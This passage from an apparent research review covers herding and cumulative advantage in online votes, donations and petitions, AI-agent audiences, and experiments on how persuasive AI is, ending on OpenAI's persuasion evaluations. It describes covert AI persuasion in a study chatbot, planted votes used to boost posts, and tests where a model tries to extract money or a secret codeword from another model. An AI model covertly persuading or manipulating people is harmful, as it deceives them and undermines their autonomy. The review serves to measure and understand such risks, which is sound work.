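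> the chance that the next person chooses it ≥ its share of all choices so far.

Suppose 15% of people would choose option A over option B if left alone, but by chance 95% of the first choosers pick A. If later people choose A at a rate halfway between their own preference and the crowd's, 55% of them choose it. Once A's combined share has fallen to, say, 75%, only 45% of the next group choose A, and its lead eventually disappears. In Pólya's urn, by contrast, an early lead never shrinks on average.

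Van de Rijt found signs of correction in the Music Lab data. In experiment 1, the rank correlation between a song's downloads and its quality was between 0.57 and 0.69 in the first half of each social world's downloads, and between 0.73 and 0.81 in the second half. The correlation could hardly have gone higher, because an equally large sample of downloads from the independent condition reached only 0.79. In experiment 2, the correlation rose in seven of the eight worlds. In the inverted worlds, the better song gained on its rival in every pair where the swap had favoured the worse one. Among the second half of visitors to each inverted world, the song that had been first before the inversion got more downloads than the song that had been last, by 75 to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other.

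These worlds closed before the process had finished, so van de Rijt ran a longer experiment in which 5,068 people chose between pairs of pictures, songs, ideas and other items. The weaker option in each pair started with about 93% of the displayed choices, yet the better one overtook it in all seven pairs. In a separate condition, where participants could see only options that two randomly chosen predecessors had picked, the weaker option kept its lead in two of the seven pairs.

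This suggests that restricted exposure is a bigger obstacle to correction than herding is. Forums restrict exposure too, since few visitors scroll down to a post with no votes. Correction also takes more time than most posts get. Van de Rijt does not dispute that visible counts exaggerate differences in success. Even after full correction, a text could have ten times the votes of one nearly as good.

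### Political parties that swap sides

Results for political opinions are closer to persuasion than results for music, because musical taste is hard to argue about. In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) recruited equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans in the United States and randomly assigned them to ten worlds. In the main experiment, 2,271 people said whether they agreed with up to 20 statements on unfamiliar issues, chosen to minimise existing party differences. Participants in eight of the worlds could see which party had so far been more likely to agree, while those in the other two could not.

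The parties did not differ significantly on any issue without this information, but clear divisions appeared with it, and these varied from world to world. In one world, Republican majorities supported and Democratic majorities opposed statements about great books, obedience and gas engines, while the reverse was true for statements about robot lawyers, licensed jurors and group loyalty.

The parties could switch sides from one world to another. In one world, most Democrats supported a statement about students' character and most Republicans opposed it, but in four others these positions were reversed. On an issue about genetic information, Democrats were in favour and Republicans against in two worlds, and the reverse was true in two others. The party more likely to agree changed between worlds on 13 of the 20 issues. For any given issue, the chance that this party differed between two influence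 worlds was 49%, about the same as for a coin toss.

The first few people largely decided how the parties split on an issue. The party gap among the first ten participants correlated at 0.67 with the gap among later participants. The gap in the worlds without influence predicted the later gap less well (the paper gives that correlation as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another).

Macy and colleagues found no sign of the correction that van de Rijt describes. They attribute this to their signal, which showed which party was ahead but not by how much. A shrinking lead therefore looked as strong as a large one until it disappeared. They argue this is realistic, because people usually know which party backs a policy but not the exact percentages.

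The results depend on how strong the influence is. In a second experiment, 2,310 people first had to choose an explanation for their party's view and predict, for a possible $100 prize, which party would agree more. This drew their attention to the statements. Views in the independent worlds then became a better predictor than the first ten participants, with correlations of 0.69 and 0.42 respectively.

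Participants in these experiments read no arguments. If a campaign had published an AI-written text on one of the issues just before Democrats came to support it, an observer would probably have credited the text with their support, even though the first ten answers could have produced the same division.

### AI agents as the audience

AI systems now choose what to read and judge the quality of texts, so they can also be an audience for AI writing. Chupilkin (2026), in *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, repeated the Music Lab design with 1,000 AI agents, each a fresh run of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent received the titles and abstracts of all 114 regular articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025 and listed the ones it would read in full. The agents chose one after another within ten communities of 100. In five communities,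 they could see how many earlier agents in their community had selected each paper.

Agents who saw these counts selected fewer papers, 14.3 on average instead of 17.3, and agreed more on which ones. The average Gini coefficient rose from 0.753 to 0.844. In a community with visible counts, about 13 papers received 80% of the selections, compared with about 23 in one without them. But the counts changed the order of the papers only slightly. The rank correlation between the two conditions was 0.953, so the agents mostly concentrated on papers they would have favoured anyway.

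The communities also differed less from one another than the human ones had. To make two communities with visible counts match, about 11% of the selections would have to move to another paper, compared with 7% without counts. Some of this gap arises because the independent agents made more selections, which makes their shares less noisy. With equal numbers of selections, the figures are 10.7% and 8.7%. The equivalent figures for people in experiment 2 of Music Lab were 30% and 10%. The agent communities probably differed less because the agents were all copies of one model with the same instructions, so their early choices varied little and chance had less effect.

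Artificial luck had a very large effect in Chupilkin's second experiment, which used twenty communities of ten agents. He gave randomly chosen papers of middling appeal a head start of five fake selections, a design that other researchers have used with people on live sites. Later agents selected a paper 60% of the time when it had the head start and 14.45% of the time when it did not. The gap was slightly larger among the last five agents than among the first five. Part of the gap may arise because papers without a head start lost selections to the ten boosted ones.

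The agents' preferences predicted human attention poorly. When the agents saw no counts, the rank correlation between their selections and the papers' citations was 0.288, and with downloads it was 0.044. The experiment used only one model, and choosing a paper took no effort because the agents never had to read what they chose. The model's training data may also have included some of the papers and signs of their reputation. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes another repeat of Music Lab with AI agents, which used newly generated songs to reduce this risk.

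AI judges that compare answers seem harder to sway. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), the median language-model judge from 2026 kept its verdict 93% of the time after a prompt claimed that 60% of people preferred the other answer, and 89% of the time when the claimed share was 90%. A judge that sees both answers may rely less on other people's preferences than an agent choosing from 114 abstracts.

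Other models' answers can have a larger effect. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) reports a test on questions that invite common misconceptions. A classifier estimated the probability that a model's answer endorsed a falsehood. The average was 0.14 when the model received no other answers, 0.09 when it received only correct ones and 0.33 when it received only wrong ones. It was 0.40 when the wrong answers also carried a label of authority.

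Researchers who use AI judges to compare persuasive texts should hide votes, download counts and other judges' verdicts from them. Even then, a thousand copies of one model are not independent readers. They can give a precise estimate of that model's preferences, but those preferences may be weak evidence of which text would persuade people.

### From songs to arguments

Visible counts probably affect attention to persuasive text much as they affected attention to songs in Music Lab. Visitors to Music Lab had more songs than they cared to try and used other people's downloads to choose among them, much like readers using votes on a crowded forum. Salganik and colleagues expected influence to be stronger in real markets, where there is advertising and media coverage and people can talk to each other. A single release of a petition or post should therefore be at least as hard to interpret as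 a single Music Lab world.

The measure of quality transfers less well to persuasion, because people can download a song without changing their minds. A song can also succeed by pleasing people who already like that kind of music, but an argument has to move people who disagree or are undecided. A post that only cyclists liked could win the most votes in an independent condition without persuading anyone to close the street.

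A parallel-worlds study that measured opinions about closing the street might also find that signature counts affect belief directly. Other people's downloads tell listeners little about whether they will enjoy a song they have just heard, but thousands of signatures are some evidence that closing the street is a good idea, even for someone who has read the petition. Participants in Macy and colleagues' experiments did change their stated opinions in response to such a signal. But the question they answered began "As a Democrat" or "As a Republican", so their answers may show party loyalty more than belief.

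## Experiments that give random items a head start on live platforms

Outside researchers cannot split Reddit or Change.org into parallel worlds. They can, however, pick items at random on a live site, give each one a vote, a signature or a little money, and see whether it then does better than items that got nothing. Because the choice is random, the effect of the head start is

> average later votes from other people with the head start − average later votes from other people without it.

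Researchers need to exclude their own votes from the total. In one experiment on Reddit, most posts finished with a score of 2 or less, so counting a single planted vote would have made a post look successful.

### One vote on a news site

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, spent five months adding false votes to new comments on an unnamed news site similar to Reddit. Of 101,281 comments, 4,049 received a false up-vote, 1,942 received a false down-vote and the other 95,290 received neither. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, point out that the site sorted comments by time instead of popularity. A false vote therefore changed the number beside a comment (s in the notation Y(m, s, r)) but not its place on the page (r).

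The next person to see a comment with a false up-vote was 32% more likely to up-vote it. This is a relative increase, so if 5% of viewers would normally up-vote a comment, 6.6% would do so after a false up-vote. The effect built up as more people voted, and these comments finished with ratings 25% higher on average. They were also 30% more likely to reach a very high rating, according to MIT News.

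False down-votes had no such lasting effect. They attracted more down-votes, but even more up-votes from people who seemed to be correcting an unfair rating. Users of the site could mark one another as friends or enemies, and these ties affected how people responded. Duncan Watts, who worked on the Music Lab experiments, told MIT News that friends tended to counter the false down-votes.

False up-votes led to herding on comments about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about economics, IT, general news or "fun", and the researchers did not know why. The result for politics matters most for AI persuasion, since people most often look for signs of persuasion in political comments.

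A false up-vote can raise a comment's score without changing anyone's opinion of it. It may draw attention to the comment, so that more people vote. Most votes on the site were up-votes, so extra votes in the usual proportion raise the score. The false vote may also attract a different mix of voters. Suppose that generous users give up-votes 90% of the time and strict users 60%. If the two groups cast equal numbers of votes on a comment, 75% of its votes are up-votes. If the false vote attracts generous users until they outnumber strict ones two to one, the share rises to 80%, although both groups judge the comment as they would have anyway. The share would also reach 80% if the mix of voters stayed equal but the false vote changed how they judged the comment, raising the up-vote rate to 94% among generous users and 66% among strict ones.

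The researchers could tell these explanations apart because they repeatedly observed whether each user voted up, voted down or abstained. Taylor reports in the *Science* paper "Social Influence Bias" that the planted votes made more people vote but did not noticeably change what kinds of people voted. Within groups of similar users, however, the share of up-votes changed. Both higher turnout and changed opinions of the comment, though not necessarily of its subject, therefore contributed to the herding.

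### Donations, ratings and awards

Voting is free and takes little effort, so people might copy votes more readily than forms of support that require more money or effort. In 2014, Arnout van de Rijt and three colleagues published field experiments on four websites that tested several forms of support. Healy (2014), in *Success Breeds Success up to a Point*, quotes their methods and results at length.

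On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, the team chose 200 new, unfunded projects and donated a small part of the target sum to 100 of them at random. Of the projects that received this gift, 70% later attracted a donation from someone else, compared with 39% of the others. The projects with the gift received an average of 2.49 later donations, compared with 1.11 for those without it.

The second site, Epinions, paid people for writing product reviews that other users found helpful. The team selected 305 new reviews that they considered very helpful and rated a random subset of them "very helpful". Two weeks later, the reviews the team had rated had received an average of 14.9 further positive ratings, while the others had received 11.4.

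On Wikipedia, the team gave an award to some of the most productive 1% of editors. *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014), a press release from University College London, reports that 40% of these editors received another award over the next five months, compared with 31% of equally productive editors who did not get the team's award. In the fourth experiment, the team added a dozen signatures to 100 of 200 new petitions on Change.org. Those petitions then collected an average of 2.32 more signatures, compared with 1.74 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.079).

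The team then tested whether a bigger head start brings a bigger advantage. In a second Kickstarter experiment, 32% of projects that received nothing from the team attracted donors, compared with 74% of those given 1% of their target by one donor and 87% of those given 4% by four separate donors. The first donor added 42 percentage points and the other three together added 13, a gain that was not statistically significant. Part of the reason is that a group already at 74% can gain at most 26 points. But Yong (2014), in *On Privilege and Luck, or Why Success Breeds Success*, reports a similar pattern on Epinions, where four ratings did little more for a review than one.

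This is weaker reinforcement than in Pólya's urn, where a message with four votes is four times as likely to get the next vote as a message with one. The researchers concluded that among equally good items, cumulative advantage alone may not produce the most extreme inequalities. The weaker reinforcement also suggests that buying support helps an item most when it has none.

### Four hundred petitions

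The uncertain Change.org result could have meant that signatures have no effect or that 200 very different petitions were too few to detect one. Van de Rijt and colleagues therefore ran a larger experiment on the same site, published in 2016. They wrote 400 petitions themselves to keep the texts as similar as possible. Each petition asked the government of a US state to reduce economic inequality through one of four taxes, and argued either that inequality is immoral or that it harms the economy. Sixty students and staff who supported all the petitions lent their names, and each petition started with 5, 23, 41 or 59 of their signatures.

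The petitions were not popular. They gained an average of 4.25 signatures from outsiders, most of them from people who signed many of the petitions. One person signed 321. Such people probably didn't weigh up each petition separately, so the researchers also counted only those who signed a single one:

| Signatures at the start | Later signatures, all signers | Later signatures, people who signed only one petition |
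|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.13 | 0.47 |
| 23 | 4.06 | 0.51 |
| 41 | 4.33 | 0.62 |
| 59 | 4.49 | 0.81 |

Among people who signed only one petition, planting more initial signatures did bring in more signers (p = 0.005). But each planted signature brought in only about 0.006 new ones, so it took about 150 to gain one more. The proposal itself mattered more. Asking for a tax on millionaires instead of a higher capital gains tax brought in 0.37 more of these signers, about as many as 60 planted signatures would have. Using moral rather than economic arguments made no clear difference.

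The experiment deliberately excluded most of the amplification on Change.org, so this result doesn't show that amplification there is negligible. It tested only the effect of seeing a larger number of signatures when deciding whether to sign. Change.org shows popular petitions on its homepage, but even 59 signatures were far too few to qualify. The volunteers only supplied their names, whereas real signers often send a petition to their friends. The visible names also belonged to strangers, and the researchers expect the names of friends to have more influence.

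The other channels could make the total effect much larger. Suppose that each signature brings k further signatures on average, and that each of those also brings k more. As long as k is below 1, one signature eventually becomes

> 1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k).

With k at 0.006, a petition that would otherwise get 1,000 signatures gets 1,006. It would get 2,000 if sharing and homepage exposure raised k to 0.5, and 10,000 if they raised it to 0.9. The experiment didn't estimate k with all the channels open, so the figure of one in 150 can't be used to rule out amplification when an AI-written petition has 10,000 signatures.

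The experiment also did not test the effect of going from no signatures to a few. Every petition in it already had at least five, because Change.org required that many to list a petition as recent. In the 2014 experiment, the dozen extra signatures may have qualified some petitions for that list, which could be why each one seemed to bring in more support.

### Random votes on Reddit

On Reddit, unlike the news site, votes also affect where an item appears. From September 2013 to January 2014, a program written by Glenski and Weninger picked the newest post on Reddit every two minutes and gave it an up-vote, a down-vote or nothing. The vote came after a random delay of up to an hour, and the program recorded the post's score four days later. A second program did the same for new comments on posts that were rising in popularity. The researchers subtracted their own votes from the scores.

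Among the 93,019 posts, an up-vote raised the final score by 11% on average and a down-vote lowered it by 5%. An up-vote also made a post 25% more likely to reach a score of 2,000, enough to count as a major hit. A down-vote did not reduce a post's chance of becoming a hit.

Comments responded differently, with no clear increase in average score after an up-vote but a 37% drop after a down-vote. This conflicts with the result from the news site, where users corrected false down-votes. The likely reason is that a down-voted comment on the news site stayed where it was, so people could still see it and up-vote it. Reddit shows only 200 comments under a post by default, so in a busy thread one down-vote may hide a comment from most readers.

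The comment results deserve some caution, however. The program was supposed to assign comments to the three groups with equal probability, but 35,704 received an up-vote, 31,830 a down-vote and 28,952 no vote. Differences this large are practically impossible by chance, so some comments may have dropped out of the data for reasons related to the votes. The three groups of posts, by contrast, were about equal in size.

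Glenski and Weninger attribute the gain for posts mainly to visibility. An up-vote moves a post up the list, more people see it, and most people who vote on Reddit vote up. This is plausible, but the experiment changed a post's displayed score and position together, so it could not separate their effects. For posts, a vote cast after an hour worked about as well as an immediate one, perhaps because most posts still have so few votes by then that one more is still early.

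People who want attention for a post can do the same thing on purpose. Glenski and Weninger call asking a few friends to up-vote a new post "vote nudging". Carman, Koerber and colleagues (2019) also studied artificial votes as a way to make threads more visible, in *Manipulating visibility of political and apolitical threads on Reddit via score boosting*.

### More views without more votes

An early vote can also make an item more visible without starting a cascade of votes. In *Good Question!*, Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026) tested this on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. In 2022 they gave one or two up-votes to 6,719 new questions chosen at random and none to another 16,137. After four weeks, the up-voted questions averaged about 88 views, compared with 75 for the others. Among questions that had no answer at the start, an up-vote raised the chance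 of getting an answer by 7.9 percentage points.

But up-voted questions received no more votes from other users. The estimated effect was −0.009 votes per question, and the data rule out a gain much larger than 0.02. One reason may be that people rarely vote on Stack Overflow. Questions without a planted vote gained about 65 views during the experiment but only 0.07 net votes, or roughly one vote per 900 views. At that rate, a dozen extra views would bring in about 0.01 votes, too few to detect and far too few to set off a cascade. New users also can't up-vote until they earn some reputation.

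The planted votes also made the people who had asked the questions 6.3% more likely to ask another within four weeks and 12.9% more likely to answer someone else's. Some questions disappeared before the researchers could collect the results, more often in the group without planted votes, so these figures are less certain than they would otherwise be for a sample of this size.

In any head-start experiment, the head start may also change how the item's creator behaves. Someone whose Kickstarter project receives a first donation may feel encouraged and promote it harder, which would bring in more donors even if none of them paid attention to earlier donations. The head start would still have caused the extra success, but through the creator's effort instead of herding.

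### Position and displayed counts

Hogg and Lerman separated the effects of position and displayed counts in an experiment with science stories, and found that position mattered about twice as much. They also measured how well the final votes matched the stories' appeal, meaning the chance that someone who saw a story would vote for it. Without counts, the correlation between votes and appeal was only 0.45 when every participant saw the stories in the same fixed order, but 0.77 when the page moved a story to the top each time someone voted for it. Displaying the counts changed these correlations to 0.34 and 0.79, differences that could easily be due to chance. The order of the list therefore had much more effect than the counts on whether the best stories won.

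The counts still influenced people's judgement. Participants who opened a story voted for it 65% of the time if its count was below the median on their screen, and 75% of the time if it was above. Participants also opened fewer stories when they could see counts, 2.5 instead of 4.3 among those who opened any, and spent 20% less time on the task.

In Music Lab, by contrast, download counts did not affect how visitors judged a song they had heard. Hogg and Lerman suggest that such differences arise because people in Music Lab were choosing songs for themselves, whereas the participants who voted on science stories were recommending them to others. Votes on a forum are closer to recommendations, so counts probably affect people's judgement there too.

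More recent evidence also suggests that position matters more. Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of the site's feed of popular posts and asked which they would like to read. Each screenshot contained ten posts, and the researchers rotated their order so that different participants saw the same post in different positions. Some screenshots showed vote and comment counts, and others hid them.

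Moving a post from the top half of the screenshot to the bottom half cut the odds that someone would choose it by about 40%, although participants rarely said that position had influenced them. The displayed numbers had no significant effect. But every post in that feed is already popular, so a large count does little to set one apart. Counts might matter more among new posts, where some have forty votes and most have none.

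Chan and colleagues also asked participants how relevant, trustworthy and well made the posts seemed. Neither position nor the displayed numbers changed their answers significantly. A high place in the feed apparently drew more attention to posts without making them seem more credible.

When researchers can't run an experiment, they sometimes try to separate the two effects with a statistical model. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025) describes a model that estimates how people would have voted on an answer if it had appeared in a different place or if its earlier votes had been evenly split. In a community about politics, the model predicted that a positive vote was less likely further down the page and more likely when most earlier votes were positive. Such a model can correct existing scores, but its estimates are only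 as good as its assumptions about how quality, position and earlier votes combine.

### Why the effects differ so much

The table shows how each head start affected later reactions from other people.

| Items | Head start | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on a news site | One up-vote | Final rating up 25% |
| Comments on a news site | One down-vote | No lasting effect |
| Reddit posts | One up-vote | Final score up 11% |
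| Reddit posts | One down-vote | Final score down 5% |
| Reddit comments | One up-vote | No clear effect on average score |
| Reddit comments | One down-vote | Final score down 37% |
| Stack Overflow questions | One or two up-votes | No effect on votes, views up 16% |
| Kickstarter projects | One donation | Later donations up 124% (1.11 to 2.49) |
| Epinions reviews | One top rating | Later positive ratings up 31% (11.4 to 14.9) |
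| Wikipedia editors | One award | Share with another award up from 31% to 40% |
| Change.org petitions, 2014 | 12 signatures | Later signatures up 33% (1.74 to 2.32), possibly chance |
| Change.org petitions, 2016 | 59 signatures instead of 5 | One-time signers up 72% (0.47 to 0.81) |

Some of the variation comes from how researchers express the results. The 2016 petitions show one of the largest percentage gains in the table, at 72%, but the baseline was so low that this amounted to a third of a signature. A petition with no other source of support would still have failed. Percentage gains are useful for detecting herding, but absolute gains are better for judging whether herding could have produced a particular hit.

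The effect of a head start also depends on how much support an item already has. Kickstarter projects with no donors gained a lot from their first donor, while petitions that already had 23 signatures gained very little from another 18. This is roughly what the theory of information cascades predicts, because signatures added after a cascade has begun carry no new information. Two similar AI-written posts may therefore fare very differently because only one got its first vote quickly, even if later votes make little difference.

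Platforms also differ in what an early vote does and in how people respond to it. On Reddit it can move a post up the page, while on the news site it changed only the comment's displayed score. Stack Overflow users rarely vote, so extra visibility brought them more answers rather than more votes. Users may also defend a friend's comment after a negative vote, as they did on the news site, whereas strangers might have voted it down too.

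Herding varies even within a single platform. On Reddit, up-votes helped posts more clearly than they helped comments. Glenski and Weninger found that up-votes significantly affected posts in only 22% of the 500 most active communities, though many of the others may have had too few posts to show an effect.

Simulations with AI readers cannot replace measurement. In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, five fake selections made AI agents about four times as likely to choose a paper. But when *Bias Cascade* (2026) tested twelve simulated readers on a comment about library opening hours, all of them up-voted it whether its initial score was +1, 0 or −1, so there was no herding to observe.

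An estimate from one platform can therefore be badly wrong on another. Researchers relying on the 25% gain on the news site would have expected extra votes on Stack Overflow that never came, and those relying on the tiny effect on Change.org would not have expected that one donation could more than double later donations on Kickstarter. To find out how much herding contributed to the success of AI-written posts, researchers need to measure herding on the same platform, for the same kind of item and preferably in the same community.

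## Controlled experiments on AI persuasion, where no crowd is visible

In controlled experiments on persuasion, researchers recruit people, usually through a paid survey site, randomly assign each of them to a message or a conversation, and ask for their views before and after. Participants see no votes or comments from other people, and ranking doesn't affect who sees a message because the researchers show it to everyone assigned to it.

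Some participants go through the same procedure without any persuasion, because answers can drift when people answer a question twice. The effect of a persuader is then

> average final view of people assigned to the persuader − average final view of people assigned to a control conversation,

usually with an adjustment for the views people started with.

### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

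*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with unusually strong human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, such as raising the state pension age, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes, with a person or an AI model who tried to raise that rating. The researchers did not tell them which it was. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

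The AI persuaders were models from four companies, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and were instructed to persuade by providing information. They raised agreement by about 13 points more than the control conversation did. The table compares the human persuaders with the control group and with the AI.

| Human persuaders | Points gained over control | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
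| 132 randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

These people were well prepared and had good reasons to try. The tournament began with 1,154 online workers and lasted three weeks. Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues and averaged eight hours of paid research. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The best persuaders in the last three groups could win prizes of up to £1,000.

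The human groups differed surprisingly little. World-class debaters beat randomly recruited workers by 3.6 points, which is less than the AI's lead over the debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues separately estimated the effect of each person in the first two experiments, and nobody's was higher than the AI's average.

About 5% of participants left before giving their final answers. In the first two experiments, fewer people left the AI and control conversations than the human ones, which could bias the comparison, but the AI's lead stays above zero under pessimistic assumptions about the people who left.

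### Speed, length and facts

In the second experiment, the researchers tried to close the gap in two ways. First, they coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. After two four-hour sessions, the debaters improved by about one point, which could be due to chance, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

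Limiting the AI's speed and message length worked much better. In the first experiment, debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word message on average, while the AI averaged 294 words and replied almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to roughly 51 words and 92 seconds per message, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 either way.

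Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage comes from the number of facts it can fit into a conversation. The limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect (on a logarithmic scale). Participants rated the slower AI about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, but only 6 or 7 points lower for enjoyment and for feeling understood. These results fit the explanation well but don't establish it, because the limits changed length, speed and the number of facts together.

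If the explanation is right, the AI's lead may depend partly on the rules of a live chat. Human persuaders could not paste in text or type while waiting for a reply, and the researchers accept that this may have slowed them down. Someone writing a petition to close a street to cars can spend a week on it and include as many facts as readers will tolerate. A model that beats a debater in a 14-minute chat may therefore have a smaller lead, or none, when both write a post.

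### Donations from a £1 bonus

A change in stated opinion may not lead to action, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, they chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional canvassers, or with an AI about an unrelated topic. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023.

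In the results published in June 2026, people who talked to the persuasive AI gave an average of 17.2p more than the control group, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.4p more. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore describe the AI as nearly three times as effective. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 12.8p. The 10.8p difference between the AI and the canvassers is more certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.4p to 15.1p.

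Linch thinks the paper overstates this result, because decisions about fractions of a pound may not resemble real donations, which averaged about £36.50 per donor in the firm's earlier campaign. The canvassers also cost £140 an hour, or about £23 for a ten-minute conversation, so no charity would raise money this way. Still, participants gave up real money and could not see what anyone else had given, so the experiment measures persuasive skill for a small action.

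In September 2026 the team contacted participants again, four and a half to ten months after most of the conversations. The attitude changes produced by both AI and human persuaders had shrunk substantially, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable. A campaign can collect a petition signature before such an effect fades, but it cannot rely on one conversation to win a vote months later.

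### Other models, other formats

Persuasiveness also depends on how people train and instruct a model. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025, later published in *Science*), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Both mattered more than personalising the arguments or using a larger model. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. An AI-written post may therefore fail because of a poor prompt rather than a limit of the model.

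Simon (2026) reports in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that this study had more than 42,000 British participants and that conversations moved them by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. The conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than single written messages, depending on the model. Most AI text on public platforms is single messages, so the conversation results probably overstate how persuasive that text is.

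Simon also describes an election experiment that Hause Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. During campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland, randomly chosen participants talked to an AI that supported one of the leading candidates. These conversations changed people's preferences between candidates more than traditional video adverts do. As in the British study, relevant facts and evidence seemed to account for most of the persuasion.

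These results seem to conflict with *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), which combined seven studies that directly compared AI and human persuaders, with 17,422 participants in total. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of AI, which is practically zero and could easily be chance.

Results varied widely around that average, and Hölbling and colleagues attribute about three quarters of the variation to real differences between studies rather than chance. Their search ended in May 2025, so the newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and several of the studies used GPT-3. Seven of the twelve comparisons tested single messages, mostly from the oldest models, while the five that tested conversations used GPT-4 or newer models. The data can't show whether conversation or newer models made more of a difference.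 The finding is best read as evidence that earlier models, on average, roughly matched ordinary human writers and persuaders.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all of these experiments, the persuasive message was certain to be delivered. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, removed that certainty while still keeping other people's reactions hidden from participants. They built a general-purpose chatbot, which 3,160 recruits used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one randomly chosen group used a version that argued against each participant's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other participants used an unmodified version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation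 about basic income at the end.

The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. The researchers estimated that in a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, eight weeks of covert argument would shift about 1 percentage point of voters, which is not statistically different from zero, and the open conversation would shift 21 percentage points.

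The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never saw a mention. Mentions were this rare even though, after five weeks, the researchers added an economics news story and suggested economic topics to encourage relevant conversations. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments measure how persuasive a chatbot is once a persuasive conversation takes place, but not how often such conversations happen.

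However, missing recipients explain only a small part of the gap between covert and open persuasion. Being assigned to the covert chatbot raised the share of people who received at least one argument for the intended side by 51 percentage points. The effect on those it reached was therefore about

> 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

Many people received no argument, which accounts for a factor of about two in the tenfold gap. The argument also had less effect on those who did receive it, which accounts for the remaining factor of about five. It had less effect partly because the covert chatbot said much less. The sentences that mentioned basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. Time may also have weakened the effect. Among people who had an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect on those reached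 was 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers warn that this comparison is not causal, because the treatment may have affected who was in that group.

Participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings for covert arguments went on to have 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats offered the fewest, but the effect on their opinions was not clearly larger. If passing mentions have so little effect, repeating them may not make up for the lack of a proper argument. Users also rated the covert version as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

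### OpenAI's test on r/ChangeMyView posts

Some developers have measured persuasion by asking people to rate arguments, which is cheaper than tracking opinions. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), a safety document for its model o1, describes one such test. OpenAI collected posts from r/ChangeMyView and persuasive human replies to them, then had its models reply to the same posts. In 3,000 evaluations, human evaluators saw a post with either a human or an AI reply and graded the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5.

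It reported the results as a percentile:

> the chance that a randomly chosen AI reply gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen human reply.

GPT-4o and the o1 models scored between about 80% and 90%. OpenAI said it would take a result above 95% as clearly superhuman.

The percentile doesn't show how much more persuasive the AI replies were. If every human reply had a true quality of 3.0 and every AI reply 3.1, a perfectly precise rating would still put the AI at 100%. In their 2026 experiments with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a new persuader from any of the human groups in the first two experiments had less than a 0.1% chance of being more persuasive than the AI. That puts the AI above the 99.9th percentile, but its lead over each group was only about 4 to 8 points on a 100-point scale.

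The evaluators also judged how persuasive a reply seemed, and OpenAI did not measure whether it changed their own views. The evaluators had not written the original posts, and a reply can impress a neutral evaluator but fail to move someone who has defended the opposite view in public. A later covert experiment on the live forum used deltas from the original posters instead of evaluators' ratings.

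OpenAI seems to have stopped using this test. Its *o3-mini System Card* still rated persuasion risk as "Medium", but its *GPT-4.5 System Card* lists only two persuasion tests, both games between AI models. In one, a model tries to get GPT-4o to give it money, and in the other it tries to make GPT-4o say a secret codeword. According to the card, OpenAI was reconsidering its approach because real-world risk also depends on how people personalise and distribute content, and on how often others see it.

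In April 2025, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* moved persuasion out of the company's system for tracking severe risks. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through measures such as rules on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* still calls the company's approach to harmful manipulation exploratory, and suggests that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand.

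Monitoring can reveal who uses a model for propaganda and how far the results spread, but reach doesn't measure persuasive skill. Games against GPT-4o don't measure how well a model persuades people either, since a tactic that works on a model may not work on people.

### What guaranteed attention leaves out
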